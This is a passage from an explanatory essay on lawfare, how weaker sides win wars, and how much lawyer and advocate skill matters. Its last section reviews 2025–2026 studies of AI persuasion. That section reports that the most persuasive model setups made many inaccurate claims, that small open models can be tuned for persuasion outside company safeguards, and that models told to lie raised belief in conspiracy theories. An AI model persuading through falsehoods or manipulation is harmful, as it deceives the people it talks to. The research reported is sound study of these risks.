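The accusation can also be true, as the ruling on Lula's judge suggests. Defendants can raise it in court by asking for a different judge, or by arguing that prosecutors spared other people who did the same thing. These claims rarely succeed because evidence of a prosecutor's motives is hard to get. They also don't settle whether the defendant is guilty, since a biased prosecutor may charge a guilty person. In November 2025 a judge threw out the Comey and James indictments because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed, without deciding whether the motive was political.

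Dombrowski and Reich prefer the term "legal statecraft", meaning the strategic use of law, legal institutions and norms as a core instrument of a state's power and legitimacy. They treat lawfare as only the coercive part of this. The rest includes writing treaties, building institutions and getting states to cooperate on problems such as pandemics. They think a government that sees law only as a weapon will spend its time attacking and defending in court and neglect the chance to shape the rules. Lobo's "lawcraft" is much the same idea.

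Either term would be fairer to a state like Mauritius, which went to court for territory it thought was its own. But both describe the work of governments, so they leave out the lawyers at Guantánamo and the Chagossian women who tried to stop the treaty. Politicians are also unlikely to adopt either term, because those who use "lawfare" as an accusation have no reason to want a politer word.

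## Redefining what counts as victory

A defendant who loses in court and then wins an election has won by a different standard. Similarly, a side in a war can lose most of the battles and still get what it was fighting for, as the FLN did in Algeria.

### Outlasting a stronger opponent

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained how this can happen. Guerrillas in Vietnam or Algeria could not invade the United States or France, so they could never destroy the larger country's ability to fight. They could only wear down its political will. Mack thought they had a good chance of doing so because the stakes were unequal. People under foreign occupation are fighting for survival, so the war comes before everything else. In the occupying country, the war competes with welfare programmes, tax cuts and other things voters and politicians want. Even at the peak of the ground war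 in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of 1% of the US population. The United States had the people and money to send many more, but not the political support.

On this account, the insurgents first have to avoid fighting on the stronger side's terms, and then keep inflicting losses. The stronger side sends more troops, which brings more casualties, conscription and inflation. People at home begin to ask why they should make sacrifices to beat an enemy that can't threaten them. The argument over the war becomes a burden in itself, because it takes up time that politicians wanted for other things. In the end the government gives in because it has run out of support, even if its leaders still think the war is right.

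Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose" and that a conventional army loses if it does not win. The two sides in such a war have different standards of victory, and the weaker side's is much easier to meet.

A small sum shows why heavy losses needn't decide the outcome. Let *W* be the total cost the weaker side will bear before it gives up, and *w* its cost per month. Let *S* and *s* be the same quantities for the stronger side. The weaker side lasts longer if

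*W*/*w* > *S*/*s*.

One side in a war can suffer twenty times the other's losses each month and still outlast it, if it is willing to bear more than twenty times as much in total. Vietnam's government said in 1995 that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975, about nineteen times the American death toll of 58,000.

Mack also discusses wars that ended differently. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 before the costs could build up, and its leaders thought control of both countries was vital. White settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa were hard to outlast because they were fighting for their own survival too. Dictatorships can hide casualties and ban protests, but a long war can still divide them. Mack described splits within Portugal's ruling elite over its African wars before April 1974, when army officers tired of those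 wars overthrew the government.

### How often the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked at wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio is

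(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50.

The stronger side won about 70% of these wars, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950. Arreguín-Toft thinks this rise is a problem for Mack, because if unequal power produced unequal resolve, weaker sides should have done about equally well in every period. He also points out that strong states often care a lot about distant wars. American leaders, for example, came to believe that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam.

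His own explanation is strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking its army. An indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas do this by avoiding pitched battles and picking off soldiers and supplies, and strong states do it by bombing cities or attacking civilians.

| Approaches of the two sides | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length of war |
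|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

Arreguín-Toft argues that wars last longer when the two sides use opposite approaches, and that this delay causes the political damage. The public in a powerful country expects to beat a weak enemy quickly, so a long war looks like failure even when the army is doing well.

Arreguín-Toft's coding favours the weaker side because it counts stalemates and ongoing wars as losses for the stronger side. This builds Kissinger's standard into the data, since a rebel group that has merely survived counts as a winner even if it was fighting for independence and hasn't got it. Counting wars still going on in 1998 as losses for the stronger side would also make the recent rise in weaker-side wins look steeper.

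Classifying the strategies also took a lot of judgement. Arreguín-Toft found four combinations of strategy in the Vietnam War, and the United States won two and lost two, but he entered the whole war as a case of opposite approaches. When he counted each combination separately, the pattern was stronger, with weaker sides winning 78% of the opposite-approach combinations and 23% of the others.

Souva (2007), in a review of Arreguín-Toft's later book, objects that terrain, technology and the type of government all influence the choice of strategy and may also affect the outcome directly. The book also reports only combined results, so readers can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War project, Arreguín-Toft's main source, and found that over 30% needed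 a correction to at least one basic fact, such as who took part or who won. Many of his cases are colonial wars that the paper didn't check, so it is hard to say how much corrections would change his results.

Strategy also explains less of the historical trend than Arreguín-Toft suggests. Opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of cases in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. At the success rates in the table, this would have raised the weaker side's share of victories only from about 26% to 33%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, perhaps nationalism, cheap modern weapons or the way he counted stalemates. The data fit the idea that long wars favour the weaker side, but some wars may have been long because the weaker side was hard to beat.

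### How people decide who won

If the stronger side gives up when its public loses patience, who the public thinks is winning matters a great deal. In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people judge this in two ways. Sometimes they keep score by comparing what each side gained and lost and how far it achieved its aims. At other times their expectations, a few symbolic events, or pressure from leaders and the media distort their judgment, a process Johnson and Tierney call match-fixing.

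One of their cases is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. By the ceasefire, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army and were within artillery range of Damascus, so Israel was ahead militarily. But Israelis had expected another easy victory like the one in 1967, so they treated the war as a disaster, and their prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned the following April. Egyptians, who had expected much less of their army, celebrated its crossing of the Suez Canal.

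Observers may also lack the information to judge who won. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Americans thought John F. Kennedy had simply made the Soviet Union back down. They didn't know that he had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Judging who won a war is partly subjective, because somebody has to choose which aims to count. Governments usually go to war with several aims and can drop the ones they fail to achieve.

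### The Tet offensive

On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, about 80,000 North Vietnamese troops and southern communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in South Vietnam. Their leaders hoped that the South's army would collapse and the population would rise against the government, but neither happened. Within days the attackers lost most of what they had taken, although the battle for Hue lasted almost a month.

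The historian George Herring puts the deaths over two weeks at 1,100 Americans and 2,300 South Vietnamese soldiers, and cites estimates of communist deaths as high as 40,000. American officers often inflated body counts, but a Vietnamese army record lists about 45,000 communist deaths in the three waves of attacks that year. The attackers had suffered enormous losses without achieving their aims.

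Many Americans saw it differently, partly because of what officials had told them beforehand. In late 1967 Lyndon Johnson's administration ran a publicity campaign to convince the public that the war was going well. In November the American commander, William Westmoreland, announced that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt", a prediction Arreguín-Toft calls infamous. By the standard the administration had set, the enemy should not have been able to attack a hundred towns at once, so even a failed offensive looked like an American defeat.

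Three events also mattered as symbols. Nineteen Viet Cong commandos blew a hole in the wall of the US embassy in Saigon and held out in the grounds for about six hours. Early news reports wrongly said they had entered the main building. The next day the photographer Eddie Adams took a picture of South Vietnam's police chief shooting a bound prisoner in the head. On 27 February the television presenter Walter Cronkite told viewers that the war would probably end in stalemate.

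The military asked for 206,000 more troops, but Johnson sent only a small fraction. On 31 March he limited the bombing of North Vietnam, called for talks and announced that he would not run for re-election. Mack attributes that decision directly to Tet and considers the offensive the turning point of the war.

Other scholars doubt that Tet turned public opinion. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the war fell gradually as American casualties rose, with no sharp break at Tet. In Gallup polls, the share who said that sending troops had been a mistake was 45% in December, 46% in February and 49% in March. The share who called themselves hawks, meaning they wanted to step up the war, rose from 56% in January to 61% in early February, but dropped to 41% by late March.

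Discontent with Johnson didn't always mean opposition to the war, either. The antiwar senator Eugene McCarthy nearly beat him in the New Hampshire primary in March, but a University of Michigan survey found that McCarthy voters who wanted a tougher war outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by about three to two.

The historian David Schmitz puts more weight on Johnson's senior advisers, who decided after Tet that the United States could not win without unacceptable sacrifices. Daniel Hallin, who studied the television coverage, argued that journalists became more critical largely because politicians and officials were already divided. In *The Myths of Tet* (2017), Edwin Moïse disputes the idea that the press turned a clear American victory into a defeat. The communists kept fighting hard for months, and May 1968 was the deadliest month of the war for American troops.

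There is a stronger case that Tet changed minds in Washington than that it turned the public against the war. Changing minds in Washington may have been enough, since the decision was the president's. But the communists deserve little credit for planning this effect. Tran Do, one of their generals, later told the journalist Stanley Karnow that they had not intended the effect in the United States, but that it was a fortunate result.

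### Claims of victory in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and both sides have since changed what they say winning would mean. At the start, Donald Trump and Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu urged Iranians to take over their government once the strikes had crippled it. Trump also said the war would keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. *Analysis-Trump's Iran dilemma* (Spetalnick, 2026) reports that Trump originally claimed the war would last just weeks.

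The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the Islamic Republic survived. Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By August, Trump was reportedly focused on reopening the strait (Ben Ari, 2026, *Trump weighs declaring ‘victory’ in Iran war even without nuclear deal*). Ships had used it freely before the war, so reopening it would only restore what the war had disrupted.

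Iran raised its standard for victory. H. A. Hellyer, a Middle East analyst, thinks its government at first wanted only to survive and later wanted more. It claimed sovereignty over the strait, and by August it was demanding reparations and an American military withdrawal. Demanding this much makes it harder for a government to claim victory if it gets less.

A ceasefire began in April, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Hussain (2026), in *No victory, no defeat*, noted that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. In early July all three governments claimed to have achieved their main aims, but Bänsch, Mischke and colleagues (2026), in *Wer hat den Iran-Krieg gewonnen?*, found the military, political and economic results more contradictory. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

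Outside analysts reached opposite conclusions. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, argued in mid-July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Iran is losing in the long run, and advises America and its allies to keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023 instead of seeking a final victory. These judgements partly use different measures, since Iran could have a strong bargaining position because of the strait and still be much weaker than it was three years earlier.

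By late August, many reports described a deadlock, including Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026). Raufoglu, in *6 Months Into The Iran War*, reported that Iran had suffered military losses but kept its leverage over the Strait of Hormuz. Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, added that the war was draining American military stocks and political support. In October, Responsible Statecraft's *By pursuing a big 'win' in Iran, Trump is destined to lose* (2026) predicted that the war would most likely end with a minimal ceasefire.

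Trump continued to claim victory. Euronews' *Trump says US has ‘won’ Iran war as Rubio reports no progress* (2026) covers his claim of 9 November alongside his secretary of state's account of the talks. Three weeks later, *Trump’s Victory Claim Blown Apart in Dramatic New Strike* (Latchem, 2026) reported another strike on Iran in the strait. As of early December 2026, the crisis there continues and the two governments have not agreed on a settlement.

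### When a new measure fails

A new standard of victory helps only if the right audience accepts it. Most Americans opposed the Iran war in polls, and Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. Many commentators partly blamed the defeat on the war and the price rises it caused. It is hard to persuade people that a war has gone well when it has made their fuel more expensive.

Later events can also discredit a claim that people accepted at first. On 1 May 2003 George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations in Iraq, in front of a banner reading "Mission Accomplished". About 140 American troops had died by then, and more than 4,000 died afterwards. The banner became an embarrassment.

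Claiming victory does not bring back lost territory or dead soldiers, even if everyone believes the claim. Egyptians' pride in the 1973 war did not return the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had held since 1967. Egypt regained it through a peace treaty signed in 1979, although that pride may have made it easier for President Anwar Sadat to negotiate. The Viet Cong never fully recovered from their losses in 1968, and North Vietnam's regular army did more of the fighting from then on. The American withdrawal, which removed the last combat troops in 1973, made a Northern victory possible, but the North still had to win by force, and its tanks took Saigon in April 1975.

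A claimed victory can still be useful if it keeps a side's supporters going or discourages its opponent, and so can a court ruling that nobody enforces. For example, the villagers' announcement about the two-year delay may keep their donors paying the lawyers. It may also convince the company's bank that the villagers won't give up, and the bank may then refuse to extend the loan.

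## How much persuasive and legal skill matters among humans

The villagers' donors might reasonably ask how much a better lawyer would improve the chance of winning. The gap between average and excellent human advocates also hints at how much an advocate better than any human could add.

The effect of a lawyer's skill is hard to measure because good lawyers, strong cases and rich clients tend to go together. A famous lawyer can turn down hopeless cases, so a long run of wins may reflect good judgement about which cases to take. Skill can also seem to matter less than it does, if people in the worst trouble look hardest for a good lawyer. The best evidence therefore comes from courts that assign lawyers more or less at random.

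### Murder cases in Philadelphia

In April 1993 the Philadelphia courts began assigning every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, who work on salary for a non-profit organisation. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), Anderson and Heaton compared outcomes for more than 3,100 defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005.

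Many defendants later changed lawyers, because they found the money to hire one or because the public defenders had a conflict of interest. By the arraignment in municipal court, only 59.2% of those assigned to the public defenders still had one, and so did 15.5% of the others. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would have brought back the selection problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by original assignment and scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of those assigned a private lawyer got a life sentence, against 19.5% of those assigned a public defender. The assignment changed the share who actually had a public defender by only 43.7 points, so the effect of having one is about

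6.7 ÷ 0.437 ≈ 15.3 percentage points.

Their preferred estimates, in the table, also adjust for things like age, charges and criminal record.

| Outcome | Average for those assigned a private lawyer | Effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
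| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for life sentences is the most solid, since it also appears among codefendants in the same case. The result for murder convictions is less certain, because without the adjustments the reduction is only 5 percentage points and could be due to chance.

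The public defenders' clients were about as likely as the others to be guilty of something, but they pleaded guilty much more often. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders talked more clients into pleading guilty to lesser charges, which spared them the worst sentences. If so, much of the useful persuasion took place in meetings with clients and prosecutors rather than in front of a jury.

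Skill is only part of the explanation. Appointed lawyers got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court, so they earned nothing for extra preparation. They also depended on judges for future work, and some judges preferred lawyers who moved cases along quickly. The public defenders spent far more time with clients, a practice one appointed lawyer called "highly overrated". They also worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses.

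### Separating skill from money

Other courts show a similar advantage for public defenders. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared codefendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%. But *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that talent explains all of this advantage. In the Texas courts it studied, court-assigned lawyers got worse results than lawyers hired by the client. Much of the gap came from differences between the cases and from the same lawyers doing worse when assigned than when hired. Less of it came from bad lawyers taking more of the assigned work.

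Comparing lawyers who do the same work under the same system helps isolate skill. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, compared 180 court-appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas, who took minor criminal cases from a rotating list. About 53% of the charges were dismissed. Replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points overall and by about 10 for Black defendants. The differences between lawyers came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity.

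The better lawyers in this group had less experience on average and were less likely to have gone to a top law school. This may be because the most able experienced lawyers had left for better-paid work. David Abrams and Albert Yoon found that each extra year of experience among lawyers in a Nevada public defenders' office cut clients' sentences by 1.7%.

The Texas figures allow a rough guess about the effect of extreme skill. One standard deviation of lawyer quality added 2.4 percentage points to the dismissal rate. If each further standard deviation added as much, a lawyer four standard deviations above average, better than all but about one in 30,000, would raise the rate from 53% to about 62%, and nearly four charges in ten would still stand. The guess could be much too low for an advocate who also had unlimited time to prepare, since even the best lawyers on the list had other cases.

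### Repeat players

In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which he called speculative and tentative, the American law professor Marc Galanter attributed much of the advantage in court to a litigant's position. He distinguished one-shotters, who go to court rarely, from repeat players such as insurers, landlords and prosecutors. Repeat players know the court staff, can write contracts with future disputes in mind, and can choose which cases to fight. They can also accept losing one case if it helps them in the next fifty.

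Suppose the quarry company has twenty sites and faces a similar lawsuit at each. It settles the sixteen it might lose and fights the four it expects to win. After a few years almost every published ruling favours quarries, and the next village has to argue against those rulings. The villagers can't do the same, because they have only one case. If they hire an excellent lawyer, the company may settle, and their strong case will never set a precedent.

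Galanter thought that specialist lawyers for one-shotters would close part of the gap but leave these strategic advantages in place. A more promising remedy is for one-shotters to organise. A national water charity that supports lawsuits against quarries can wait for the village with the best facts, as human rights groups do when they choose test cases. This also takes skill, but in choosing disputes rather than arguing them.

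### Lobbying against the status quo

Lobbyists are professional advocates too, and their clients pay well. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. They selected the issues by choosing lobbyists and asking each which issue they had most recently lobbied Congress about (review in the APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010), so the sample includes many disputes that no journalist covered.

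Money was a poor predictor of who won. Leech and Pfaff, who later returned to the project, report that the richest groups were usually not the most likely to win. One reason is that lobbyists work in coalitions. Baumgartner's slides for a 2008 class count 214 sides across the 98 issues, just over two per issue, so rich and poor groups often ended up as allies. Money can still have influence, because existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in earlier decades, and those groups now only have to keep it from changing.

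Only a handful of the 98 issues were substantially reframed over the four years, although lobbyists tried hard to present them favourably. The officials and lobbyists who work on an issue usually know it well, and rivals are there to answer any new argument. Under those conditions, strong frames tend to cancel each other out, as they did in Chong and Druckman's experiments. A lobbyist seeking change may also need the agreement of several committees, both houses and the president, while an opponent may need to persuade only one of them to do nothing.

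### Persuading voters

Elections force a decision by a fixed date, but most voters pay little attention. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random subset of voters. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Their own nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero.

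Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact long before election day had some effect if researchers measured it straight away, but the effect usually faded. Campaigns could also change votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. In one state, the labour group Working America used early experiments to decide whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman report that this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have.

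Quality is easier to study in adverts, because a campaign can make several and compare them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every test of candidate adverts that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning groups in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and about half a million respondents. The average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 in the presidential race.

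These effects were measured in a survey, minutes after viewing. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* repeats the conversion of these effects to real campaigns, which makes them about a hundred times smaller.

The standard deviation of the adverts' effects was roughly half the average effect, so a good advert might be 50% more effective than an average one. But it was very hard to tell in advance which adverts would be good. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories, such as that adverts work better if they are negative, make people angry or feature ordinary citizens. None of these features consistently predicted the effect on votes across different sets of races.

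Testing adverts was more useful than theory. In a simulated Senate campaign, every $200 spent on adverts gains one vote. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing. If it spent part of that money on making and testing several adverts, then ran the best, it would win 1,581 more, an increase of about 32%. With $5 million, testing would add 15,197 votes to 25,000, or about 61%, so a weaker party with little money would benefit less. The simulation assumes that, outside the survey, the differences between adverts shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. If the other side also tests its adverts, some of the advantage should cancel out.

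Choosing the best advert from a larger set also brings diminishing returns. If the adverts' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half the average, the best of ten is about 1.8 times as effective as an average one, and the best of a thousand only about 2.6 times. A much better writer might produce adverts outside that range, but there is no evidence in the archive that any of the 51 campaigns had found such a writer.

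Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the top tenth of adverts can persuade people on any topic. The company sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this. If the claim is right, though, a campaign may gain more from making a good advert about the current issue than from changing the issue.

### Where skill has large returns

Skill seems to matter most when a particular person has to listen and decide. A judge must read the brief, and a prosecutor with a heavy workload has to respond to an offer of a plea. Skill also matters more when the facts leave room for argument, as the Texas cases suggest. It matters much less when the audience can ignore the message or when the advocate wins only if several busy institutions act. Even a small effect can decide a close election, where 15,000 votes may be enough.

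The villagers' lawsuit shows how these conditions combine. The earlier estimate of a 23% chance of winning assumed that the judge was 40% likely to hear the case, with the blockade's 5% chance as a fallback. A perfect courtroom advocate who won every case the judge agreed to hear would raise it to

(0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.05) = 43%.

Most of the remaining risk is that the judge never hears the case. A good lawyer can also reduce that risk, for example by choosing the villager whose well is nearest the pit as the plaintiff.

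### The feats people remember

Historical cases overstate the importance of skill because people remember the attempts that worked. Suppose 1,000 weak parties each try to recast a dispute. A hundred have brilliant advocates and a 6% chance of success, while the other 900 have ordinary advocates and a 3% chance. On average, 6 of the first group and 27 of the second succeed. Brilliance doubles the chance of success, but ordinary advocates still account for about four in five of the successes, and historians may well attribute those to brilliance too.

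Riker chose his twelve stories to illustrate successful manipulation, so they can show how a manoeuvre works but not how often. Estimating that requires counting the failures too, as Baumgartner and colleagues did by sampling issues before they knew the results. Selection can also hide skill, because historians have very little to write about when a company handles a dispute well by quietly piping in clean water before anyone sues.

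Lincoln's question at Freeport is famous because he later became president, while hardly anyone remembers that Trumbull had asked it first.

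## How persuasive AI models are

Even excellent human advocates seem only moderately more effective than ordinary ones. AI models did better than world champion debaters in the toughest test so far, a series of text conversations about policy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the first version in June and have since added a follow-up survey. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or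 a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. Before the first experiment, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For comparison, they recruited 132 ordinary people. The debaters voted on which proposals to use, so they could pick the ones they expected to argue best.

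Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how their results compared with the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect on opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
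| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

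The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The money was real, but £1 is very little to give up, and the canvassers might have done better in person.

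Most of the effect on opinions had faded by September 2026, when the team surveyed people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after talking to the AI about donating, people were no longer detectably more generous than anyone else.

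### Why the AI won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers invited the debaters back to see whether a coaching tool could help them catch up, and 43 came. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

After this, the debaters' messages became 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. When each group of debaters is compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that drop came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

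The researchers then limited the AI's replies to roughly the length of a debater's and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under 2 points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how fast it can produce text, which lets it fit more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them.

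If this is right, the AI's advantage over the debaters came from having more facts available and typing faster, not from judging people more subtly. That advantage should matter more in a live conversation than when both sides have weeks to prepare. The experiment may also have slightly exaggerated it, because the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made only four or five, yet they tied. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points. If each tripling added that much, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by more than 3 points. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones.

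In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 3.8 points when researchers told the AI not to use evidence, compared with 10.3 points in one version where it could. Halving the length of its replies cut the number of claims by about a third but made no detectable difference to how much belief fell. Facts clearly mattered, but beyond some point extra ones may add little.

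Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and found that an instruction to use facts and evidence made some models more persuasive and others less. GPT-5 increased the share of people who took its side by 20.4 points when it was simply told to persuade, but by 11.0 points when it was told to use facts and evidence. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive, but those that urged people to act, such as by signing a petition, were. These last findings are only correlations, since a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to somebody who already seems to agree.

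People's assumptions about AI may also make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

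This can't easily explain the AI's win over the debaters, because nobody told those participants what they were talking to. But it suggests that an AI would lose little persuasiveness by disclosing that it is an AI. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't make it detectably less persuasive.

### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested many ways of making AI more persuasive. In it, 19 models talked to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues.

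| Change | Extra effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

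The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the estimated gain from using a hundred times more computing power.

For the third and fourth rows, the researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. A group with little money could probably do the same, and it would avoid the safeguards that companies put on their models.

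Personal information helped surprisingly little, adding no more than 1 point in any version. In some versions, the models were given the person's starting opinion and reasons. In others, they had also been trained on details such as age, gender and party. This is some evidence against the idea that AI persuades by modelling each listener closely, but the models had much less information about each person than a friend or a long-used chatbot would have.

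The researchers also told some models to use moral reframing, which had worked in Feinberg and Willer's experiments. Those models did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They may have used the technique badly, or it may work better in a short message than in a conversation where the listener can answer.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

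The false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up produced more falsehoods but no significant gain in persuasion. The falsehoods more likely appear because a model that has to produce a great many factual claims runs out of true ones. But they don't seem to hurt a persuader much either. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

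In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The models had their usual safeguards, but their instructions allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People even trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

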